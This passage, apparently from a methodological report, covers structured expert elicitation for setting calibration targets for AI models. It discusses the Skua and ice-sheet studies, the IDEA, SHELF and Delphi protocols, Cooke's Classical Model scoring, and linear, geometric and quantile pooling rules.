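In 2017, researchers tested these steps with the Australian Department of Defence. The department was considering an aircraft it had never flown, code-named Skua, and wanted to know how many it would lose over the fleet's life. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the department put 17 questions of interest and 15 calibration questions to a panel of experts. The experts replied by spreadsheet, then met in two-day workshops to discuss the results and revise their estimates. Twenty experts completed both rounds.

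The analysts excluded eleven of the twenty experts from the scoring because they had looked up, or already knew, at least one source of the calibration answers. Some had misread the instructions and followed links they were supposed to avoid. The analysts also discarded one duplicate question, which left nine experts and 14 questions. In the first round, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for only five of the 14 questions, or 36%. Rescaling explains little of this shortfall, because perfectly calibrated experts with bell-curve beliefs would still have captured more than three-quarters of the true values even if they had always stated 50% confidence. Hemming and colleagues note that earlier engineering studies found similar overconfidence.

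Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights helped far more than anything else. The average's 90% ranges contained 13 of the 14 true values, or 93%, but they were about twice as wide as a typical expert's, so the average was better calibrated largely because it was less precise. Discussion improved the calibration of eight of the nine experts, whose ranges typically contained two or three more true values than before, but six still failed the Classical Model's test of statistical accuracy. The average's ranges still contained 93% of the true values after discussion. With nine experts, all of them men, and 14 questions, the exact figures could easily have been different.

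A much larger collection of forecasts shows the same fault. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. For each forecast, they worked out where the known true value fell in the expert's distribution. If the experts were calibrated, the true values would be spread evenly across the percentiles, but they cluster at both ends.

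One of the 49 studies is the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation, for which Nane and Cooke print each expert's results. Twenty experts estimated 16 calibration quantities. In at least 128 of the 320 comparisons (40%), the true value fell outside the expert's 90% range, compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated experts. The experts also tended to make similar errors. For one quantity, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts. Differences between the quantities explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell relative to the experts' estimates, and differences between the experts explained less than 2%.

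This limits what averaging can do. The average may be close to the truth if half the panel guesses too low and half too high, but if 18 of 20 experts guess too low, the average and any target built from it will be too low as well.

### Comparing reasons and revising the estimates

After the first round, the organizers show everyone all the estimates under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the value very high or very low. To answer, the experts have to consider evidence against their own view, which should counter availability and confirmation bias. The Skua workshops produced a list of more than 207 factors that could raise or lower the losses.

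Discussion also catches plain mistakes. One question in the reef study asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see per two-minute tow. In one group, all but one participant estimated 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining estimate pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The largest body of evidence on discussion comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2011. About 150 people used IDEA to answer questions on world events, in groups of about ten. Hanea and colleagues found that most people who changed their estimates moved toward the right answer. People who commented more and shared more material also scored better, though well-informed people may have had more to contribute. The study had no comparison group that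 gave second estimates without discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

In a group, a dominant member can sway the rest, and members who value harmony may agree too readily. To guard against this, IDEA keeps the second estimate private and anonymous and does not require agreement. In the tournament, members' answers were about as closely correlated after discussion as before it, which suggests that people were not just copying one another. However, these participants had little reason to protect their status. Contested questions tend to attract professors who have argued in print for years, and they may behave differently.

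### Four protocols compared

| Protocol | Contact between experts | What the experts give | How the result is formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | None directly; a facilitator circulates anonymous summaries | Individual estimates over several rounds | By convergence, or in some versions by averaging after a fixed number of rounds |
| SHELF | Discussion with a facilitator, usually in person | Individual distributions, then a joint one | By agreement on a single distribution |
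| IDEA | Discussion with a facilitator between two private rounds | Lowest, highest and best values, with a confidence level | By averaging, usually with equal weights |
| Classical Model | None needed while experts give estimates | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for target and calibration questions | By averaging with weights based on calibration questions |

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, differs most from the others because the group itself settles on the answer. Experts first work separately with a facilitator. They may give quantiles or divide their probability among intervals, for instance by placing counters in bins. The group then discusses how their answers differ. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing everything, so the group can produce a distribution that no member fully believes.

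Soares and colleagues think group discussion helps when little is known, because experts can learn from one another. But seeking agreement may make the final distribution too narrow, and the method needs an experienced facilitator. Delphi estimates usually converge over the rounds, but critical reviews that Hanea and colleagues cite found that convergence doesn't necessarily make them accurate, and that feedback works better when it includes the experts' reasons.

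Soares and colleagues found little to no evidence that any one approach is more accurate than another, so the choice depends mainly on how the result will be used. They advise against consensus methods when a decision-maker wants to see the full range of expert views, and setting a calibration target on a contested question is such a case. The combination used in the Skua study is probably the best fit. It used IDEA for the discussion and private estimates, and borrowed calibration questions from the Classical Model. This keeps each expert's distribution separate and provides some evidence of how far to trust each one.

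### Choices for an AI target

A developer needs many contested questions to measure calibration, but experts tire. The IDEA guide recommends at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and its timetable for a single remote panel allows for 20 to 30. At least ten of those should be calibration questions. If each panel answered 17 questions of interest, as the Skua panel did, a target covering 300 questions would take 18 panels, or 270 people with 15 experts on each. Each panel needs up to four months of preparation, then two to six weeks for the elicitation. A developer with a smaller budget would do better to spread a few dozen questions over several fields than to ask one panel about many closely related quantities, since a single shared error could spoil all the answers.

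Deciding who counts as an expert is harder when the questions are about AI itself. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know AI research but, as far as the researchers know, have no special skill at forecasting. Employees of AI companies may have seen systems nobody else has, but they also have money and reputation at stake, especially if their employer's model is the one to be tested. A panel of outside researchers, experienced forecasters and a minority of company employees, declared as such, seems reasonable. Since the mix of camps affects the target, the developer should publish its admission rule before inviting anyone.

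Most published elicitations would be hard to audit. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Twenty-three of them used some form of expert elicitation, but only four gave specific detail on the method. For a calibration target, an outsider should be able to check at least the following:

- the exact wording, order and answer format of the questions, with every change made between rounds;
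- the rule for admission, the number of people who declined or dropped out, and the panel's declared interests;
- the briefing material, and when the experts received it;
- each expert's estimates from both rounds, under a code name, with the reasons given;
- every excluded answer and why the analysts excluded it;
- the calculations that turned the answers into distributions.

The Skua study shows why exclusions belong on the list. Twenty experts took part, but the scores came from only nine, which a reader would not guess from the number of participants. Hemming and colleagues disclosed this and compared the answers with and without the other eleven experts. Excluding them made little difference to the averages on the questions of interest.

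Publishing all the panel's answers online, as the IPCC does with its confidence labels, lets a model match them by looking them up or training on them. To limit this, the developer could publish the method and questions right away but leave the experts' answers to some questions with an outside auditor until testing is over.

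## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The Classical Model scores each expert on the calibration questions for statistical accuracy and information, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.

### Statistical accuracy

Statistical accuracy compares how often true values fall in the four ranges set by an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles with the probabilities those ranges should hold:

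$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$$

The analyst counts how many of the $n$ true values fell in each range and divides by $n$ to get the observed shares $s$. Relative information, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the two:

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

A range that contained no true values adds nothing to the sum. The total is zero if the shares match $p$ exactly, and it grows as they move further from $p$.

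Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match $p$ exactly, so the analyst has to know how large a gap luck alone could produce. If the expert's quantiles are right and the questions are independent of one another, $2nI(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of ranges, because the shares must add up to 1). Statistical accuracy is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed:

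$$SA = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2nI(s,p)\right)$$

Take two invented experts who have each answered ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | $2nI$ | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

For Expert A, the calculation is

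$$2nI = 20\left(0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.05} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.45}\right) = 1.50$$

A calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large about 68% of the time, so A's results give no reason to doubt A's calibration. Expert B's 90% ranges missed six of the ten true values. A calibrated expert would do that badly about 0.2% of the time.

This is the p-value of an ordinary statistical test, but *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) stresses that the Classical Model uses it to measure how well the data support an expert, not to reject anyone. Most experts would fail if it were used as a test. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) plots the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% of them are below the conventional threshold of 0.05. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports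 that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications, between 2006 and early 2015, were statistically accurate.

### Information

Calibration alone can be of little use, so the information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background. The analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that lies in the expert's $k$-th range, the information score for the question is

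$$I(p,r) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions.

Suppose the interval for the ice sheets runs from −20 to 220 centimetres. The glaciologist who gave quantiles of 8, 30 and 110 centimetres scores 0.70. A colleague with the same median but a range half as wide, from 19 to 70, scores 1.29. Halving the range roughly doubles the score, as Cooke also notes.

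The information score doesn't depend on where the true value is, except that the true value can stretch the interval used to calculate the score. An expert can therefore be confidently wrong and still get a high information score. The score also reflects how concentrated the expert's probability is, not just how wide the range is. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 for a percentage with another who gives 15, 17 and 75. Their scores are almost the same (1.14 and 1.15), because the expert with the wider range has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

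The analyst also chooses the background. The usual advice is to use one that is flat on a logarithmic scale when the experts' answers span more than about four orders of magnitude. Because the interval depends on every expert's answers, information scores from different panels aren't strictly comparable.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cutoff $\alpha$:

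$$w_e \propto SA_e \times \mathrm{Inf}_e \quad \text{if } SA_e \ge \alpha, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If A has an information score of 1.0 and B has 2.0, then without the cutoff, A's product is 0.683 and B's is 0.0036, so A gets 99.5% of the weight. B is twice as informative, but A's statistical accuracy is almost 400 times higher. Cooke intended accuracy to dominate in this way. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Information matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy; if B had been as accurate as A, B would have received two-thirds of the weight.

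The cutoff is there to encourage honesty. Cooke proved that, with enough questions, experts can expect their best score only by stating the quantiles they believe, but the proof requires a cutoff. It doesn't say where the cutoff should be, and analysts set it in three ways:

- They can choose the value that gives the combined distribution its best score on the calibration questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.
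- They can use a conventional threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01.
- They can set it so low that everyone counts. If they decide this after seeing the scores, the guarantee of honesty no longer holds.

The guarantee is also weak when there are few questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme gives experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each question. It may not. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten true values, with five above the expert's medians and five below, scores 0.55. Giving an absurd range on one question could raise the score to 0.68, because 90% ranges should miss one true value in ten. The gain is small and the absurd range would be easy to spot, but the expert still has an incentive to get that question wrong.

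Cooke argues that experts with zero weight haven't been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. Zero-weight experts also still help set the interval for the information score. In an earlier ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane re-examined, only two experts had weight in the optimized combination. Yet removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

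Cooke's argument needs checking each time it is applied to a contested question. If everyone who thinks the ice cliffs will hold falls below the cutoff, the remaining experts can't represent that view, however well they scored. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps more experts than the optimal one and often performs almost as well. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation as a case where the two cutoffs gave very similar results.

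These are global weights, which are the same for every question. Item-specific weights replace an expert's average information score with their score on each question, so experts who know less about a question can lower their own weight by giving a wider range. Suppose two experts are equally accurate and equally informative on average, which gives them global weights of 50% each. On the question about Antarctica, one scores 0.5 for information and the other scores 1.0, so item-specific weights give the less certain expert only 33%. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. Item-specific weights produced a better combined score than global ones in only 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane reviewed.

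### What ten questions can show

Experts usually answer ten calibration questions, which makes the test coarse. A perfect score of 1 requires 5% of the true values to fall in each outer range. With ten questions that would be half a value, so no expert can score above 0.83, and a perfect score is possible only with at least twenty questions. A single answer can also change the score substantially. If one of the five true values in A's upper middle range had fallen below the 5% quantile instead, A's statistical accuracy would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30.

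In an odder example from Hanea and Nane, two experts state identical outer quantiles on ten questions, and each has one true value fall below that range and one above it. They differ only on four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts in the range below it, which makes the split around the median uneven. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't treat differences between scores well above 0.05 as meaningful. But the weights depend on those differences, so if the two experts were equally informative, the one with the less accurate medians would get 68% of the weight.

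A test with ten questions can also miss moderate overconfidence. Suppose three of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, with counts of 2, 4, 3 and 1. The score is 0.31, well above the threshold. With a hundred questions and the same proportions, the score would be about one in ten million. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions.

Cooke argues that ten questions are enough to identify large differences between experts, which most panels have, without exhausting the participants. In a reply to critics, Cooke (2008) acknowledged that it is not uncommon for the combined distribution's statistical accuracy to change by a factor of two or three when one of ten questions is removed. An analyst can repeat the calculation with each question left out, and should distrust any weights that depend on a single answer.

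### Why not use an ordinary scoring rule?

Nane and Cooke object to scoring each expert by their average Brier score. The Brier score is proper, but they argue that proper scoring rules reward honesty, which is not the same as quality. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert's average score is the same whether 50 tosses come up heads or all 100 do, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities.

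Their main example has two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 100 days at 5%, 15 of the 100 days at 15%, and so on. For the miscalibrated forecaster, it rains on 99 of the 100 days in each group above 50%, but on only 1 of the 100 days in each group below 50%, even when the forecast is 45%.

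Nane and Cooke use Brier's original version of the score, which is twice the one given earlier. Lower scores are better, and the calibrated forecaster averages 0.34 while the miscalibrated forecaster averages 0.18. The miscalibrated forecaster also does better on the logarithmic score. The Brier scores would be equal only if it rained on 17 days in each of the lower groups and 83 days in each of the upper groups.

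A defender of the Brier score can reply that this ranking is correct, because the miscalibrated forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and the calibrated one doesn't. The score can be split into a penalty for miscalibration and a penalty for failing to separate the outcomes. Over the 1,000 days, the calibrated forecaster's penalties total 0 for miscalibration and 335 for failing to separate the outcomes, and the miscalibrated forecaster's total 155 and 20.

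Expert 2's miscalibrated forecasts are the better guide for many decisions, although Cooke warns, "Woe unto anyone basing his decisions on expert 2's forecasts". Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. They carry it on 500 days whichever expert they follow, but they get caught in the rain on 125 days with the calibrated expert and only 5 with expert 2. Expert 2's forecasts also do better at thresholds of 10% or 90%, or anywhere between two groups.

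Cooke's warning makes more sense when the number itself matters. An insurer who priced cover on a 45% chance of rain would charge 45 times too much, and a risk analyst who used the 45% in a larger calculation would carry the error into the result. After 1,000 days, the miscalibrated forecasts would be easy to correct by reading every figure below 50% as 1% and every figure above it as 99%, but ten or twenty calibration questions don't provide enough data for such a correction. A calibration target consists of probabilities that a model is supposed to match, so it is reasonable to put calibration first when choosing experts for it. The Brier score is still a good way to find out which forecaster can tell the outcomes apart.

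The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution of a quantity, but its value depends on the units. The same error produces a larger score in centimetres than in metres, so an average over questions about temperature, money and ice would mostly reflect the choice of units. Statistical accuracy and information avoid this problem because they have no units.

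### How much the measure matters

The standard measure depends only on which range a true value falls in, so a value just above the expert's 95% quantile counts the same as one ten times higher. Nane and Cooke therefore tried a version of the CRPS that converts each true value to its percentile in the expert's distribution, which removes the units. Rongen and colleagues then compared it with the standard measure and three common statistical tests, using data from 530 experts in 49 studies. The alternatives all need a full distribution, so the team built one from each expert's quantiles in two ways, by spreading the probability evenly within each range and by fitting a smooth curve known as the Metalog.

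| Measure | Experts above 0.05, even spread | Experts above 0.05, smooth curve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (standard) | 27% | 27% | Ignores the position within each range |
| CRPS, without units | 32% | 18% | Misses a tendency to guess too high or too low; rewards ranges that are too wide |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% | Depends heavily on the assumed curve |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% | Less sensitive to overconfidence |
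| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% | Less sensitive to overconfidence |

The share of experts who seem well calibrated ranges from 17% to 62%, depending on the measure and the curve. The two tests that pass the most experts are relatively insensitive to overconfidence, the most common fault, so the higher figures don't mean that the experts are better than the standard measure suggests. The choice of curve is also close to guesswork. In studies where experts had given five quantiles, Rongen and colleagues hid two and tried to recover them from the other three, but neither method did so reliably.

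Rongen and colleagues advise against the CRPS version because experts could improve their scores by making their ranges too wide. They keep chi-square as the default, mainly because it doesn't need an assumed curve, and consider Anderson–Darling the most promising alternative. The choice of measure mattered less for the final weights than the table suggests. When all the experts kept some weight, switching between measures other than the CRPS mostly made no significant difference to the combination's statistical accuracy. The choice mattered more when analysts optimized the cutoff, because which experts were selected then depended on the measure. This is another reason to avoid relying on one or two experts.

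Getting close to the answer and knowing how far off one might be seem to be largely different skills, and a calibration target depends on the second. Nane and Cooke picked the expert with the smallest average percentage error in each of the 49 panels, and half of these experts had a statistical accuracy of about 0.02 or less. A developer who chooses experts only by how close their best estimates are to the truth may therefore choose poorly calibrated ones.

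### Finding good calibration questions

The method assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions of interest. This is more plausible if the two sets are similar. Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by whether they come from the same subject and whether they concern the future:

| | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
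| Same subject | Most desirable | Reasonable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable | Last resort |

Suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the World Health Organization will publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 in December, questions about those figures are well suited to calibration. Questions can also come from unpublished reports. For example, analysts who want to know about future salmonella cases in Dutch provinces could ask about past outbreaks recorded in confidential files. When a parasite turned up in an oyster species where nobody had studied it, analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

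Calibration questions should match the questions of interest in the kind of judgment they require, as well as in subject. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who did well at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. The questions should also require experts to weigh several sources of uncertainty rather than recall facts. If the answers already exist, a facilitator should be present when experts reply, even if only by video call, so that nobody looks up the answers.

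Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a panel with up to 35 questions of interest, though they acknowledge that this figure comes from experience, not research. Many more are needed if the questions are yes-or-no. Experts give the same three quantiles for every quantity, so fifteen such questions test each quantile fifteen times, but an expert answering fifteen yes-or-no questions may use a given probability only once or twice. A developer should therefore ask about quantities wherever possible. An expert's answer about how much the ice sheets will raise the sea also provides a probability that the rise will exceed half a metre.

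Long-run questions are hard to match with test questions whose answers are known. Glaciologists can be scored on their predictions of next year's ice loss, but they can predict it fairly well by extending the recent trend. Sea-level rise by 2100 may depend on whether ice cliffs collapse, and next year's figures will provide little evidence about that. One-off events are even harder to match, because there may be no earlier cases to ask about. Hanea and Nane concede that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring subjects. For such questions, a good score is useful mainly as evidence that an expert can express uncertainty sensibly in the field, but it doesn't show that the expert has the right theory of ice cliffs.

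### Weighting experts without calibration questions

If no suitable calibration questions exist, an analyst can look for other signs of a good forecaster. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested 21 ways of combining probabilities. Many of them gave more weight to people who showed such signs, including narrower ranges, more varied reasons, longer comments, larger changes of mind after discussion, and higher marks on a quiz of relevant knowledge.

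The paper used three sets of forecasts. In the smallest, 25 participants judged whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. This was the only set with enough information to try every method. The other two came from the IARPA forecasting tournament and covered 155 and 304 world events.

The differences between methods were small. Across the 15 methods that didn't need the extra information, average Brier scores on the research findings ran from 0.11 to 0.15, and the ranges for the tournament sets were narrower. Most methods did slightly better than a simple average. Weighting by willingness to update was the best method on the research findings by a measure of how well forecasts separate true claims from false ones, but it was among the worst on the other measures and on the tournament set where it could be tested. Weighting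 by the variety of reasons did poorly on the Brier score and was mediocre otherwise, but the participants had discussed the findings face to face and may not have written down all their reasons.

The most successful method took the simple average, without weighting people, and pushed it toward 0 or 1. Hanea and colleagues had tuned the size of the push on the same data. The push helped because the average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. On a contested question nobody knows which side is right, so pushing the average could just as well make it worse.

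Hanea and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear whether such substitutes are worth the extra effort. They tested the substitutes on probabilities of events, not on the ranges a sea-level target would need. A developer without calibration questions would do better to weight the experts equally and say so. The experts' reasons and changes of mind are still worth recording, because they help others judge the panel's work.

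## Combining the experts' distributions into one

Once each expert has a weight, the analyst still needs a formula for combining their distributions. The common formulas give similar results when the experts roughly agree, but can give very different ones on contested questions because they handle disagreement differently.

### Three pooling rules

Let expert $i$ have weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The linear pool averages probabilities. For a quantity, the analyst averages the probabilities the experts give that it is at most $x$:

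$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x)$$

The geometric pool multiplies the experts' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

$$f(x) \propto \prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}$$

For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so it is also known as the log-odds pool:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

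Quantile averaging applies only to quantities. The analyst averages the values the experts give for the same percentile $r$:

$$F^{-1}(r) = \sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(r)$$

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of two experts whose 90% ranges for a quantity are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which both experts would reject because neither gave it more than a 5% probability. The linear pool puts about 45% of the probability in each expert's range and very little between them. The geometric pool's result depends on the shape of the experts' tails, but if both distributions are normal, its 90% range is also 5 to 6.

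The variance of the linear pool explains the difference. If expert $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\mu$ is the pooled mean, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

The second term measures how far apart the experts are, so under the linear pool, disagreement widens the combined distribution. Under the other two rules, if the experts' distributions are bell curves, disagreement doesn't affect the width. In Cooke's case, each expert's standard deviation is about 0.3. The combined distribution's standard deviation is 5.0 under the linear pool and about 0.3 under the other two rules.

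Most experts are overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width partly corrects for that, as it did for the Skua panel. If every expert's ranges were already calibrated, the pooled range would be too wide.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reproduce a proof that quantile averaging takes the harmonic mean of the experts' densities. The slope of a quantile function is 1 divided by the density, so averaging two quantile functions gives

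$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

The harmonic mean formula combines the experts' densities at the same percentile, not at the same value, so a region can get most of the probability even if both experts gave it almost none. In Cooke's case, the region from 5 to 6 gets 90%. A harmonic mean does stay close to the smaller number; for 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, wrongly infer from this that regions where one expert sees little probability tend to get little in the result.

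Their practical objection is stronger. On the calibration questions from 33 studies, the quantile average's statistical accuracy fell below the 5% threshold in 18 studies and below 0.1% in nine.

Analysts often average quantiles without realizing it, by averaging the experts' best estimates. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, presumably because some very high guesses pulled the average up, while the median of the linear pool was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from taking the median of an equally weighted linear pool.

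### Small probabilities

For yes-or-no questions, the choice between the linear and log-odds pools matters mainly when an expert gives a probability near 0 or 1. Experts at 30% and 60% pool to about 45% either way. Experts at 1% and 50% pool to 25.5% linearly but only about 9% in log-odds, because odds of 1 to 99 are very far from even.

The log-odds pool avoids two faults of averaging described earlier. It gives the same answer whether the analyst updates each expert's distribution on new evidence before pooling or updates only the pooled distribution. And if two experts agree that ice loss in Greenland is independent of ice loss in West Antarctica, a geometric pool over the four possible outcomes keeps them independent.

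The log-odds pool gives each expert close to a veto. If four experts say 10% and one says one in a billion, the linear pool is 8% and the log-odds pool is about 0.3%. An expert who says exactly zero makes the log-odds pool zero, whatever the others say.

### The same two experts under each rule

Take Experts A and B from the scoring example, whose performance weights were 99.5% and 0.5%. Suppose A now gives percentiles of 10, 30 and 80 centimetres for some contribution to sea level, and B gives 50, 60 and 70. The analyst assumes a flat density between percentiles. A puts 45% between 30 and 80, and two-fifths of that interval lies above 60, so A's probability of exceeding 60 centimetres is

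$$0.4 \times 45\% + 5\% = 23\%$$

B's is 50%. For the tails, the table spreads each expert's outer 5% over the interval used for information scores, 3 to 87 centimetres.

| Rule | Chance of more than 60 cm | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 36.5% | 55 | 12 to 78 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 23% | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 43% | 58 | 13 to 80 |
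| Quantile averaging, equal weights | 27.5% | 45 | 30 to 75 |

A model that assigns 25% would be close to the target under two of these rules and far from it under the other two, even though the experts' answers are the same. Quantile averaging puts the median at 45, although B gave less than a 5% chance that the value was below 50.

Another problem with the geometric pool is that its result depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. If the analyst had asked only whether the value would exceed 60, the log-odds pool of 23% and 50% would have been 35%, not 43%. The linear pool gives 36.5% in both cases, which makes it easier to defend as a target. It also preserves disagreement best, so it is the sensible default for contested questions. A developer can still report the log-odds figure where small probabilities matter.

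### Distributions with two peaks

When experts are sharply divided, a linear pool of their distributions has two peaks, and summarizing it with one number can be badly misleading. In Cooke's case, the pooled mean is 5.5, a value both experts consider very unlikely.

If the combined distribution has more than one peak, the organizers should first go back to the panel. Bamber and colleagues wrote in a 2016 commentary that when experts split into two schools of thought whose ranges don't overlap, the question may be ambiguous or the experts may have different knowledge or experience. If the peaks remain and nobody can trace them to a particular theory, the analyst should publish the distribution as it is, since a target can have more than one peak.

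If the peaks do come from rival theories, it is better to split the question. Let $T$ be the claim that Antarctica's ice cliffs will collapse and $R$ a rise of more than half a metre. Each expert then gives three probabilities, which combine as

$$P(R) = P(T)\,P(R \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(R \mid \text{not } T)$$

Of the ten glaciologists, six said 95% and four said 10%. Suppose all ten would say 97% if the cliffs collapse and 8% if they hold. Then the six must give collapse a probability of about 98% and the four about 2%, so they disagree only about whether the cliffs will collapse. The developer gets two targets that are hardly contested, plus a narrower question that more evidence might help answer.

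Experts may also disagree less about theories than their favourites suggest. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes workshops on earthquake shaking held by the committee behind the SSHAC guidelines. The experts gave varied answers when asked which single model they would use, but when they could spread weights over all the models, different experts chose remarkably similar weights.

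Sometimes experts disagree about one piece of evidence. Budnitz and colleagues describe an integrator who decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values but can't be dismissed for moderate ones. The integrator draws a combined curve that reflects this judgment, without using fixed weights, and records the reasons. This curve can represent the evidence better than an average, but another integrator might draw a different one.

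Reporting a range is right when nobody can defend any set of weights. This happens if the size of each camp depends on who accepted the invitation, the calibration questions don't separate the camps, and the experts can't put a probability on the underlying theory. But almost any model's answer would fall within a range of 10% to 95%, so a question like this is a weak test.

### How one expert can dominate the mean

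When probabilities are very small, a single high one can determine the linear pool. Suppose four of five seismologists put the annual chance of severe shaking at a site at one in a million, and the fifth puts it at one in a thousand. The equally weighted mean is about one in 5,000, which is 200 times the majority's figure, and 99.6% of it comes from the fifth expert. The median is still one in a million. A low outlier has far less effect. If the fifth expert had instead said one in a billion, the mean would be 0.8 in a million, only slightly below the majority's figure.

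The best-known case is the pair of seismic studies that led to the SSHAC guidelines. In 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each published seismic hazard estimates for nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, but the medians differed much less, a pattern that a few very high estimates would produce.

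The studies had also used their experts differently. To predict ground shaking, Livermore asked each member of a panel to weight a set of models and deliberately kept discussion to a minimum. EPRI had a few people at one consulting company choose three models and weight them.

Budnitz and colleagues warn that with equal weights, one indefensibly high estimate can "swamp out the impact of all the other experts", and say this has happened in some studies, which they don't name. They don't blame one person for the gap between the Livermore and EPRI results. They chose not to carry out a forensic review of the two studies, and they report that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the difference, though they count the inputs and the procedures for handling them among the main reasons. A dominant outlier is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

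Their clearest example of an outlier is an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. They suggested giving this kind of expert a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. In the invented example above, that weight would lower the mean to about 11 in a million, which is still eleven times the majority's figure.

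A mean that depends on one expert can still be correct. If the fifth seismologist has a one-in-five chance of being right, then one in 5,000 is the correct figure for someone deciding how strongly to build. But that figure depends almost entirely on whether the one-in-five weight is justified. The analyst can find such cases by recalculating the pool with each expert left out in turn, and should then examine the reasoning of any expert whose removal changes the result a lot.

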